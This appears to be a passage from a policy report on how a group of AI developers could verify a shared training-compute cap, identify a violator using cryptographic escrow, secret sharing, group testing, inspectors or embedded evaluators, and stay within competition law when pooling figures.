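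The European Community planned to use this option. The European Commission (2001) proposed committing the Community and its member states to meet their targets jointly, with an emission level for each. When such an organisation is itself a party to the protocol and the group misses its combined target, Article 4 makes each member state responsible for its own emission level, both individually and together with the organisation.

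The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, signed in 1990, set limits for two groups of states corresponding to NATO and the Warsaw Pact, including a limit of 20,000 battle tanks per group between the Atlantic and the Urals. Within these limits, each country declared its own maximum and its actual holdings, which inspectors from other countries could check. The group limits addressed the main worry, that one alliance might build up enough force for a surprise attack, while the national figures showed which country was responsible for any excess. The national figures proved useful when the Warsaw Pact dissolved in 1991, because there was no longer an alliance to hold responsible for its former members.

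### A state's total and a company's breach

When a limit applies to a whole country, the total may be enough to decide who is responsible to the treaty partners. Suppose two states each agree to keep their developers' total compute below 120 units, and one reports a verified 130. The other doesn't need to know which developer caused the excess, since it made the agreement with the state. Similarly, under the Kyoto Protocol, a country is responsible for all the emissions it agreed to count, including those from private factories and cars.

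Holmstrom's obstacle doesn't arise between the states, because each is a group of one in the terms of his proof. If one state exceeds its limit, the other can respond, for example by suspending its own limit, without punishing anyone who complied.

The national government then has to find the culprit, which is much easier to do within one country. It can require companies by law to keep records, send inspectors, and fine the right developer. It can also collect every company's figure by name and give its treaty partners only the sum, though they still learn the national total. If the government prefers not to see the figures either, it can fine all its developers alike, but it faces the same costs and complaints as in the example with B.

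The treaty should make the state responsible whether or not it knew about the breach. Otherwise a government could secretly encourage a company to overrun and then claim it could not find the culprit. But if one company could cause a breach by accident, the partners may prefer to give the state a few months to correct it before responding.

### When nobody needs to be punished

A total is more useful when the response doesn't depend on finding a culprit. Suppose a government expects the industry's training compute to grow by half in a year, and the total doubles instead. The government could hire more safety testers or bring forward a planned law.

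The total could also trigger a review. For example, if it reached 90 units under a cap of 100, all five developers would have to explain their plans to the regulator in confidence. If a review costs each developer $200,000, and measurement errors cause an unnecessary one every five years, each pays an average of $40,000 a year for false alarms. In the worst row of the earlier table, equally frequent false alarms cost each developer $20 million a year. The review has to stay cheap, because one that stopped everyone's training for a month would amount to a group penalty.

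Fisheries often use a harsher trigger. Segerson's *Group Incentives for Environmental Protection and Natural Resource Management* (2022) describes limits on a whole fleet's catch, which managers typically enforce by closing the fishery. The Hawaiian swordfish fleet, for instance, has had a joint limit on the sea turtles it catches by accident. An AI agreement could similarly stop all large training runs for the rest of the year once the total reached 100. But a shared limit can encourage boats to race to catch the fish before others do, and developers would likewise have a reason to start their biggest runs in January. Giving each developer a fixed share would prevent the race, but the regulator would again have to find out who exceeded theirs.

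A government can also hold a penalty in reserve. Segerson and Wu (2006) studied an arrangement in which polluters can cut their emissions voluntarily, under threat of a tax on the total. Whether the cheapest set of cuts is the only stable outcome depends on the design of the tax, including whether the regulator can apply it retroactively. A threat of individual reporting might work similarly on AI developers. They could keep their figures private as long as the total stayed below 100. If it went higher, each would have to report its own compute to the regulator from the following year. Developers that wanted to keep their figures private would share a reason to stay under the cap, but the threat would do little to deter one that didn't mind reporting.

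Any such trigger needs a rule for developers or states that refuse to cooperate. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that an agreement could define refusal as a procedural violation, and notes that nuclear inspectors can treat refusal as a sign of a more serious breach. If C won't take part in the review, the regulator can penalise C for refusing without proving that C used too much compute.

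## Can the responsible developer be identified after a breach?

A verifier can identify the responsible developer only if the group prepares for this before a breach, because a developer that has just exceeded its share has a strong reason to resist a new check. Countries with a joint Kyoto target also had to prepare in advance.

Suppose again that B uses 35 units instead of its agreed 25, which takes the verified total from the cap of 100 to 110. Each developer has also published a commitment to the amount it used (the sealed figure described earlier). The group still has to decide who can open B's commitment, and when.

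### Declarations that open one entry at a time

Nuclear negotiators have a similar problem. The United States wants North Korea to declare all its nuclear sites, but North Korea doesn't want to hand over a list of targets. Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2019), in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, propose a declaration that North Korea could complete at the outset and reveal gradually:

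1. North Korea writes an entry for each site and seals every entry separately.
2. It combines the seals into one short code and gives the code to the United States. Changing any entry later would change the code.
3. Before an inspection, it opens the entry for that site and shows that the entry belongs to the code. The other entries stay sealed.
4. Inspectors compare the entry with what they find, and the two sides move on to the next site when the negotiations allow.

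The declaration has an entry for each of about 150,000 points on a map of the country, including the empty ones. If the United States suspects an undeclared site, it can name the coordinates, and North Korea can prove whether it listed that point. If it did, the inspection can wait; otherwise, a special inspection has to show that nothing forbidden is going on there.

An AI developer could make an entry for each data centre and month. Philippe and colleagues also describe entries with an inner layer that opens later. The outer layer could hold the compute used, and the inner layer could hold a list of training runs. If each year's declaration is signed together with the code from the year before, a developer can't rewrite its earlier declarations.

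If the total is 110, opening all five yearly figures would identify B but would also reveal the figures of four developers that did nothing wrong. Those four could instead use the range proofs described earlier to show that they stayed within their shares, which B can't do. Since the other four shares add up to 75, everyone would also learn that B used at least 35. Perry and Zhukov (2025) propose similar proofs of compliance with a treaty's warhead limits in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*.

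Only the developer can open its own entry, and Philippe and colleagues don't discuss what happens if it refuses. If the pool's total is verified, a developer that refuses alone can't hide its figure. When A, C, D and E open theirs, the verifier subtracts their combined 75 units from the total of 110 and gets B's 35. But if C also refuses, the verifier learns only that B and C together used 55 units against a combined share of 45, so B might pay C to refuse.

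If refusal counts as a breach in itself, as suggested earlier, its penalty should be at least as large as the one for the overrun it might hide. Developers could pay a deposit and lose it if they miss the deadline for opening. The deposit would have to be large, because a few million dollars wouldn't worry a frontier developer much. *Smart treaties* (2025) examines whether software could collect such penalties automatically and concludes that automated enforcement is hardly possible, that a trusted third party would still have to arbitrate, and that deposits in ordinary money have fewer drawbacks than cryptocurrency.

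It can also be hard to tell whether a developer is refusing to open its seal or can't because it has lost the random number behind it. Keeping several copies of the number guards against loss but gives hackers more places to find it.

The group should test the system before a breach occurs, and the developer shouldn't choose which entries to open, since it would start with the harmless ones. The *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025) from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, suggests that a state could use public random numbers to select missile silos and then show by satellite imagery that they are empty. A pool could pick one of its 60 monthly figures in the same way and have an inspector check it.

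### Keys split among guardians

Others can open a developer's figure without its help only if they have the key. The developer could split the key among five guardians so that any three can rebuild it but any two learn nothing about it. This method, Shamir's secret sharing, can also recover totals when a participant drops out.

Suppose B's key is 7. B picks two random numbers, 3 and 2, and calculates 7 + 3x + 2x² for x from 1 to 5. The guardians receive 12, 21, 34, 51 and 72. Any three of these points determine the curve, and its value at x = 0 is the key. The first three guardians, for example, calculate 3 × 12 − 3 × 21 + 34 = 7. Real systems use much larger numbers and keep only remainders. B also has to prove that the pieces belong to its sealed figure, or it could hand out pieces of a useless number.

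When the total exceeds 100, the verifier asks the guardians to act. Each guardian independently confirms the total and decides whether to send its piece. The guardians don't know which figure to open, so the developers should first have a few days to prove that they stayed within their shares. The guardians then need to open only the figures of developers that haven't provided this proof, which solves the problem of B and C refusing together.

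The number of guardians required for opening should be high enough to make improper opening unlikely, but low enough that opening is still possible when some guardians are unavailable. The table assumes that each guardian has a 5% chance of being hacked, bribed or coerced during the year, and a 10% chance of being unavailable when needed, independently of the others.

| Guardians needed, out of five | Chance that an attacker can open a figure | Chance that the group can't open it after a breach |
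|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 0.12% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 8% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 41% |

The guardians' risks are rarely independent, so a three-out-of-five threshold can be weaker than it looks. If all five run the same software, one flaw could expose them all. If three are in the same country, its government could order them to hand over their pieces. And if the same five serve every developer in the pool, whoever compromises three of them gets everyone's figures.

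Two rival states could each appoint two guardians and jointly choose a fifth. Neither state could then open a figure alone or block an opening that the other state and the fifth guardian supported. The fifth guardian would effectively decide every dispute, so both states would have a strong reason to pressure it.

Guardians who combine their pieces in secret leave no trace in the cryptography. A partial remedy is to make opening slow. If each key also has a missing part that takes a computer two weeks to find, the guardians can still open one figure after a breach, but opening every developer's figure every month would take a lot of computing. The guardians could also delete their pieces when the year's figures are no longer needed, although nobody can verify that they kept no copies.

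### A protocol that names the violator itself

The developers could avoid guardians by building the disclosure into the calculation. The protocol would compare the total of the five hidden figures with 100, and each figure with its developer's share. It would name a developer only if the total exceeded 100 and that developer exceeded its share. This would require six comparisons and a few multiplications of hidden numbers, which five companies could easily manage.

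If B uses 35 and the others keep to their shares, the output is "110, B". If B uses 30 but D uses only 5, the total is 100 and the output names nobody, so B's overrun stays secret. Disclosure depends only on the total, so no official decides when to name a developer. The group could also have the protocol print B's excess, though the name alone may be enough to start an investigation.

This lets one developer expose another. In the second case, E could use 6 units instead of its 5. The total would rise to 101, and the protocol would name both B and E. E might accept a small fine for its one-unit overrun to embarrass a rival it suspects of a much larger one.

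An automatic rule also can't take account of circumstances such as a faulty meter. If a meter reads 3% too high, A's 40 becomes 41.2, and in a year when the group is over its cap, the protocol names A because of a measurement error. A margin of a few units would prevent some of these mistakes. Sending the name to a small panel would be safer, because the panel could check the records before anyone announced it, but the developers would then have to trust the panel to keep what it learns confidential.

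Special chips could prevent the breach itself. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes processors that could halt a training run that exceeds a limit, under rules that a group of states might set together. There would then be no violator to identify unless somebody defeated the hardware. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends caution with tools that both verify and enforce, for instance by requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

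### Searching with smaller totals

A group of developers that can compute only totals can still find a violator by computing totals for parts of the group. Laboratories use the same method when they test many blood samples together and retest only the batches that come back positive. If exactly one of eight developers broke the rule, three rounds are enough, because each round halves the number of suspects.

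Suppose developers F, G and H join the original five with shares of 8, 6 and 4, which raises the cap to 118. This time C uses 30 units instead of 20, everyone else uses exactly their share, and the total is 128.

| Round | Group tested | Combined share | Units used | Remaining suspects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D | 95 | 105 | A, B, C, D |
| 2 | A, B | 65 | 65 | C, D |
| 3 | C | 20 | 30 | C |

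Either the verifier or the group can start the search. Each total uses the original sealed figures, so C can't change its answer between rounds.

However, innocent developers lose much of their confidentiality. Anyone can subtract 65 and 30 from 105 to get D's exact figure, 10. A can subtract its own 40 from 65 to get B's 25, and B can find A's figure in the same way. Only E, F, G and H keep some protection, because others learn only that they used 23 units together.

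It would be better to calculate all three totals at once, for groups that overlap:

- A, B, C and D
- A, B, E and F
- A, C, E and G

Each developer belongs to a different combination of these groups. The first and third groups are each 10 units over their combined shares and the second isn't over, so the violator is C, the only developer in the first and third but not the second. This takes one round instead of three. It also protects innocent developers better, because nobody can work out D's figure from these totals, and at least three developers would have to work together to learn another's exact figure.

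Both versions can go wrong if several developers use more or less than their shares. If C is 10 over, D uses nothing and F is 3 over, the whole group is 3 over. In the first round A, B, C and D appear to comply, so the search moves to the other half and ends with F, missing C's much larger overrun. With the overlapping groups, two violators can make an innocent developer look guilty. If C is 10 over and F is 3 over, all three groups exceed their limits, which is the pattern for A. But the amounts would reveal the mistake, since A alone would have put every group over by the full 13.

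A search with yes-or-no answers avoids most of this. The group counts the developers in each half whose sealed figures are above their shares. This reveals no developer's figure, and D's low figure can't cancel C's high one. But if the group can check those answers, it could ask all eight developers to prove they complied. Searching by halves, which saves a lot of work when testing thousands of blood samples, saves very little with eight developers.

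### Sending in inspectors

The pooled total could also trigger an ordinary inspection. The regulator would visit the developers one at a time, compare their records with their sealed figures, and stop when it found the source of the extra 10 units. If one of five developers is responsible and the regulator has no idea which, it will inspect an average of two innocent developers before reaching the violator.

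The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* of ways to verify AI agreements says that inspectors could count chips, look for tampering and install cameras almost immediately with current technology. It also suggests requiring data centres to log what their chips do. The logging has to start before a breach, because a power reading that nobody recorded at the time isn't available later.

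An inspection can show why a breach happened as well as where. B might have misjudged how efficiently its chips would run, or hidden a training run from its own board, and those call for different responses. But the inspectors will probably see far more than a compute figure, and the work is slow. The outside investigators who examined OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face had six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

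### Evaluators who are already inside

Inspectors already working inside the company could answer faster. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. By the end of November, Anthropic had started to provide it, and OpenAI had agreed to something narrower.

Anthropic first chose the consulting company Accenture for embedded evaluation. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says embedded evaluators can verify that Anthropic keeps its safety commitments and can report incidents. Critics doubted the choice because the two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentions an open letter in which evaluators argued against such commercial ties.

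In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access and would publish its results. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre Claude a METR* reports that the team has six members and that staff may share almost everything with them except user data, legal information and details of model architecture. The last exception could matter for a compute cap, because an evaluator who doesn't know a model's design can't calculate how many operations its training required, though chip records would be a substitute for those details.

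OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the organisations that will study whether models behave as intended and whether safeguards and monitoring work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six for four months, while Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot. None of the four is tasked with checking how much compute OpenAI uses.

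The terms are also more restrictive than the pledge suggested. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with employees who aren't on an approved list, and one safety researcher said no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for this work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the arrangement doesn't meet the pledge of employee-level access.

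Limits on what evaluators may publish matter even more after a breach. Mowshowitz quotes terms that let Apollo publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer told Apollo that OpenAI had exceeded its share, OpenAI could decline to confirm it. Apollo could then say publicly that OpenAI had declined, which might prompt the other developers to ask questions.

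Redactions have already limited one report on Anthropic, METR's study of how fast the company's AI development was accelerating, which was separate from the embedded evaluators' work. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* says METR concluded that the rate had roughly doubled in a year, but that Anthropic's redactions limited how METR could communicate more detailed estimates. Anthropic lists compute among the information it considers too commercially sensitive to publish, so an embedded evaluator might know exactly how far the company had exceeded its share but be unable to disclose the number.

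A pool could work with much less than employee-like access. It would need one evaluator at each developer, with the right to check the developer's records against its sealed figure and its share, and to publish a single yes or no. Anthropic and OpenAI can't provide that for the whole group. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI signed the White House accord in September, but NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports only a voluntary promise to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator".

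The evaluators should also be different people at each company. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so in a pool it could know as much as a coalition of the two. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that the companies, worried about leaks to rivals, have discussed barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

A state with legal powers depends less on a company's permission. California sued OpenAI in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the attorney general described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

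### Cheating in the protocol

Exceeding a limit and sabotaging the calculation are separate offences that need separate evidence, because a developer can do either without the other. Some protocols have identifiable abort, which means that if someone makes the calculation fail, the honest participants find out who it was.

| What B does | Does identifiable abort expose B? | Has B exceeded its share? |
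|---|---|---|
| Uses 35 units and enters 35 | No | Yes |
| Uses and seals 35, then tries to enter 25 | Yes | Yes |
| Uses 35, fools the local checker and seals 25 | No | Yes, and the total hides it |
| Uses 25 and breaks off the calculation | Yes | No |

*Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) explains why this matters for audits. The system it describes, Arc, lets several organisations train an AI model on data they keep secret from each other and investigate the model later if something goes wrong. Cryptographic receipts ensure that the organisations supply the same data to the audit as to the training. Lycklama and colleagues accept that a participant could make training fail anonymously, but they require identifiable abort for the audit, because otherwise anyone with something to hide could stop it without fear of consequences.

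In their system, only the participants in the calculation learn who stopped it. They say that proving this to outsiders too would add prohibitive overhead. This is a problem for a pool whose verifier only receives the result, although the overhead may be more manageable for five numbers than for an AI model. A simpler solution is for the verifier to join the calculation and enter 0, which makes it a participant without changing the total.

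Some failures will be disputes about messages. If A says C never sent its piece and C says it did, nobody else can tell who is lying. With the secret sharing described earlier, C can settle the dispute by publishing that piece, which on its own reveals nothing about C's figure.

The fine for sabotaging the calculation should be at least as high as the fine for the worst breach that sabotage could conceal. If B would pay $11 million for exceeding its share but only $5 million for sabotage, it will sabotage the calculation. The group should also allow a few days for a second attempt, because a network failure can look the same as a refusal.

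### How the designs compare

The times in the table are rough estimates for a group of five to eight developers that has already sealed its figures and computed a verified total.

| Design | Secrecy before a breach | Speed of attribution | Parties trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escrow opened by its owner | High, since only the owner can open a figure | Hours if developers cooperate, longer if several refuse | Nobody with the figures, but someone has to penalise refusal |
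| Keys split among guardians | High unless three of the five are compromised | Days, while guardians confirm the breach and agree to act | Any three guardians |
| Automatic disclosure | High, with no outside keyholder | Minutes, together with the total | The people who wrote and checked the protocol, and the accuracy of the inputs |
| Totals over parts of the group | High, but the search itself exposes some innocent developers | Hours | The other developers not to collude |
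| Inspection after the total | High until the inspectors arrive | Weeks or months | The inspectors, who see much more than the figure |
| Embedded evaluators | Lower, since they may know the figure all along | Days, if their contract lets them answer | The evaluators, and the developer that sets their access |

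## Does competition law let rival developers pool their figures?

Competition law doesn't forbid rival developers from pooling their figures, but American law no longer offers them a clearly safe way to do it. The legal risk is lower if only a regulator sees the total, and lower still if a law requires developers to report their figures.

The main American rule is Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which bans agreements in restraint of trade. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, explains that courts apply it in two ways. They usually condemn agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output "per se", without asking whether the particular agreement did harm. They judge most other agreements, which would normally include an exchange of figures, under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits for competition against their harm to it.

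### How a total can weaken competition

Companies that can see each other's choices may compete less. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026), which explains a settlement with the data company Agri Stats, gives the reasons. A company has less reason to cut its prices if it expects rivals to notice and match the cut. A cartel can use shared data to catch members that cheat, and companies that already watch each other can start a cartel more easily. Even averages and anonymised figures can have these effects.

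Plans are especially sensitive because a developer can learn much more from them than from past figures about what it has to do next. Suppose the five developers pool the compute they intend to use next year, and the total is 100 units, the same as this year. B plans to use 25 again, so it learns that its four rivals plan no overall growth. If B was considering a larger cluster just to keep up, it can drop the idea, and its customers will wait longer for a better model.

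Agri Stats collected data from nearly all the large American chicken, pork and turkey processors and sold them reports on each other. In its complaint, printed in the Federal Register's *United States et al. v. Agri Stats, Inc* (2026), the government says the processors used these reports to predict one another's output. For example, the reports showed how many young breeding hens each processor had placed on farms. The hens start laying about six months later, so processors could use the number to predict how much chicken was coming. In 2009 the head of Sanderson Farms told investors that his company had no reason to expand, because he had concluded from Agri Stats' data that "nobody's going to ramp up". Developers could make a similar forecast from orders for AI chips.

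In another of the complaint's examples, an industry total was enough to prompt a call for higher prices. Agri Stats circulated a weekly figure for all the chicken in processors' freezers. In March 2011, after the figure had fallen for six weeks, the head of Mountaire Farms wrote that the sales staff should raise prices.

The comparison with AI is loose. Chicken is a commodity, so processors compete mainly on price, whereas AI models differ in quality, and training compute is more like research spending than frozen stock. A total for training compute would probably affect how fast developers innovate more than what they charge in the short term. Compute set aside for serving customers is more comparable to frozen stock.

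Verification increases the antitrust risk, because the Justice Department considers shared data riskier when competitors trust it. Agri Stats, for example, audited the data it received. Sealed figures and local checks would give rivals, as well as the verifier, more reason to trust a compute total. Hiding the inputs doesn't remove this risk, because the harm comes from the published result.

### The old safety zone

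Until 2023, American companies had a rule of thumb for sharing data. It came from policy statements on health care that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the other federal antitrust agency, issued in the 1990s. Steptoe's *The DOJ Withdraws Three Outdated Antitrust Enforcement Policy Statements* describes them as creating "safety zones", in which the agencies would not challenge certain conduct, including surveys of prices and wages. Paul, Weiss' *DOJ Antitrust Division Withdraws Three Health Care Policy Statements* (2023) notes that companies in many other industries designed their own exchanges around them. The main conditions for a survey were:

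- A third party collects the data.
- The data are at least three months old.
- At least five companies contribute to each statistic.
- No company accounts for more than 25% of it.

The running example has exactly five contributors, and B's 25% just passes, but A's 40% is too high. For A's share to fall to 25%, the other four would have to use 120 units, twice what they use now. Leaving A out doesn't help, because only four developers would remain and B would have 42% of their total. The real industry would have failed more narrowly on Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025, which give OpenAI about 28% of the five developers' computing capacity and Google DeepMind about 26%.

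Secure aggregation might also have failed the first condition, since no third party collects any data. That would have been odd, because the protocol hides each figure from competitors better than most trustees could.

An exchange outside the zone wasn't automatically illegal, but the agencies gave no assurance that they would leave it alone. In February 2023 the Justice Department withdrew the statements, calling them "overly permissive" on subjects such as information sharing, and said it would judge cases one by one. The FTC followed, according to the American Action Forum.

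In December 2024 the Justice Department and the FTC also withdrew their 2000 general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. In February 2026 they asked for comments on a replacement and listed information sharing as a possible topic. aicentral later reported in *The “Safety” Cartel* that the comment period had closed and no new guidelines had appeared.

### The Agri Stats case

According to the complaint, processors could easily identify the companies in Agri Stats' anonymised reports. The reports replaced company names with codes, but they listed every participating company and plant at the front. They also gave some figures to four decimal places, so a reader who recognised a plant in one report, perhaps from an unusual product, could find it in the others by searching for the same number. An employee of Butterball, a turkey processor, boasted of identifying the companies in one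 ranking "with 100% certainty". At Tyson, staff from several departments worked on what the company called the "naming process". The government alleges that Agri Stats knew about this and did nothing to stop it.

The government's economist, Marc Rysman, estimated that when Agri Stats suspended its pork and turkey reports, pork prices fell by up to 14.7% and turkey prices by up to 13.6%, allowing for other influences. These are the plaintiffs' estimates and were never tested at trial. The two sides settled in May 2026, and Duane Morris' *DOJ Proposes Antitrust Settlement* notes that nobody admitted anything.

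The settlement still needs a judge's approval, but a court order already makes Agri Stats follow its terms. The company must stop its sales reports. It can report most data on production, costs and labour only as averages, and it can't reveal who contributed or how many companies did. The data must be at least 45 days old on average, and at least 90 days must have passed since any production decision they reflect. Anyone may buy the remaining reports, including the grocery stores and restaurants that Agri Stats used to turn away. The American Economic Liberties Project complains in *Economic Liberties Condemns DOJ for Dropping Agri Stats Meatpacking Cartel Case* that the company's consultants can still meet with competing processors, with only an unenforceable promise not to advise them on prices.

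The settlement also sets minimum group sizes, some for Agri Stats and some for a subsidiary that publishes price reports.

| Rule | Fewest contributors | Largest share allowed | The five developers, with A at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Former safety zone | 5 | 25% | Fail |
| Agri Stats' broader statistics | 3 | 70% | Pass |
| New price categories at the subsidiary | 5 | 50% | Pass |

These numbers apply only to Agri Stats, so other companies can't rely on them. They still give some idea of what the government would accept in 2026, and the limits on size are looser than the old ones. The statistical tests described earlier show that such limits guarantee little when rivals already know a lot.

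An AI pool would have more trouble with the ban on naming contributors than with the age limits. A verifier must know which developers a total covers to tell whether it is complete, and there are so few frontier developers that anyone could guess who contributed. A calendar-year total published the following April would be old enough to meet the age limits, but a total of next year's plans would not.

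### The European approach

EU law also prohibits agreements that restrict competition. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors treat pricing plans and current or future production capacity as especially sensitive information for competitors to share. If they exchange such information, the Commission may find a restriction "by object", which means it doesn't have to prove any effect on the market.

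The guidelines are less strict about data aggregated enough that readers would struggle to work out any one company's figure. But they warn that when there are very few companies, even a total can help them coordinate, for instance by revealing that one of them has stopped doing so. They also consider historical data less risky, but set no fixed age at which data become historical, because that depends on how quickly the market changes.

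By this standard, five developers would take a serious risk by exchanging their individual compute plans. Sharing only the total of those plans would be less risky but still hard to defend in such a small industry. Sharing last year's total would be the safest of the three, since compute figures go out of date quickly.

### When developers agree to slow down

The law is much stricter if the total supports an agreement to limit compute. A cap of 100 units with a fixed share for each developer looks like a cartel's production quotas, and the checks and fines described earlier look like how a cartel catches and punishes members who cheat. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could see an agreement to slow AI development as a restriction on output or innovation, and that statutory protections for joint research only partly cover such agreements.

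Felstead applies the law to the four versions of coordinated pausing that Alaga and Schuett proposed:

| Version | Risk under Section 1 |
|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Low, if each developer really decides alone |
| A pausing agreement | High, because a court may treat it as a restriction on output |
| A mutual auditor | Lower, since objective tests by an independent auditor would help the developers argue for the rule of reason |
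| Legal requirements | None for a pause that the law requires |

Developers that each slowed down independently while watching a shared total might still face a lawsuit. Lawfare quotes Anthropic as expecting to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so too, and Felstead notes that courts don't treat companies as conspirators just because they follow each other's lead. But the developers would have to agree to share a total, and the Agri Stats complaint challenges that kind of agreement even without a deal on prices or output.

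Anthropic has asked for clearer rules since at least 2024, when it told the US government that guidance on safety coordination would reduce legal uncertainty. Another article in Lawfare proposes that the agencies promise to judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further and asked for a "narrow waiver" for some safety conversations (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). OpenAI's top lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the companies didn't need a waiver to talk about safety. By 7 October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026).

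The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, though he said this was his personal opinion. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law left enough room for safety work and offered to meet any developer with a concern. He alluded to a 2014 statement that allows companies to share technical information about cyber threats. A pooled count of attempted break-ins would fit that statement fairly well, but a compute total wouldn't, because the statement doesn't cover information about output or strategic plans.

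Critics suspect that safety is a cover for restricting output. Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the request for an exemption a pretext for a cartel. aicentral argues that a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence when its competitors' models pass it. A compute cap has the same weakness. If the five developers divided 100 units according to what they use now, a sixth developer would have no share.

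Some antitrust lawyers take the other side. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and help competition. John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, a consumer group, thinks the developers made things harder for themselves by talking about slowing down when they could have emphasised joint safety protocols, with slower releases as a consequence. Developers who followed his advice would pool test results or incidents first and compute later.

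Developers that want more certainty could describe their pool to the Justice Department and ask for its view through its business-review process. A favourable answer wouldn't stop state attorneys general or private plaintiffs from suing, and private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses.

### If only the regulator sees the total

The simplest remedy is to withhold the total from the developers. The harm in the Agri Stats case came from rivals watching each other, and developers can't react to a total they don't see. This inference from the government's reasoning seems strong, but it is not an official rule. Alaga and Schuett similarly suggest that having a third party, such as a regulator, pass on warnings about dangerous models could ease some antitrust concerns.

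This needs only a small change to the secret sharing described earlier. Each developer would send its column sum privately to the regulator instead of announcing it, and the regulator would work out the total and keep it secret. The developers' published commitments wouldn't reveal the total either, as long as they also sent the sum of their random numbers only to the regulator.

The regulator could reveal the total by acting on it. If it reviewed the industry whenever the total reached 90 units, the developers would learn from each review that they had reached 90. Its staff could also disclose too much. According to the Agri Stats complaint, an account manager told the turkey processor Cargill that it was charging one grocery chain 24 cents more for a product than the chain's other supplier. Cargill could work out its rival's exact price by subtraction, as B could in a pool of two.

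Developers that hope to slow down together would get little from this arrangement, because they couldn't see whether their rivals were slowing down too. It also wouldn't make a private compute cap legal, because such a cap restricts output no matter who sees the total.

### If the government requires the reports

Section 1 applies only to agreements, and a developer that submits its figure because a statute requires it hasn't agreed to anything with its rivals. This is true of developers that report incidents under the California and New York laws. But the duty to report protects only the reporting, so developers can still break the law if the state publishes a total and they use it to coordinate. Even without coordination, a published total can weaken competition as much as one the developers had shared voluntarily.

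Government encouragement protects a developer less than a legal duty would. The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so a developer that shared figures under it couldn't claim that the law required it to.

The law also has to require the specific thing the developers do. Clubic recalls a European case in which carmakers worked together on technology to reduce emissions and then agreed not to do better than the law required. The Commission fined them about a billion dollars, even though regulation had set the minimum. A government that wants a compute cap should therefore set the cap itself rather than leave developers to agree on one.
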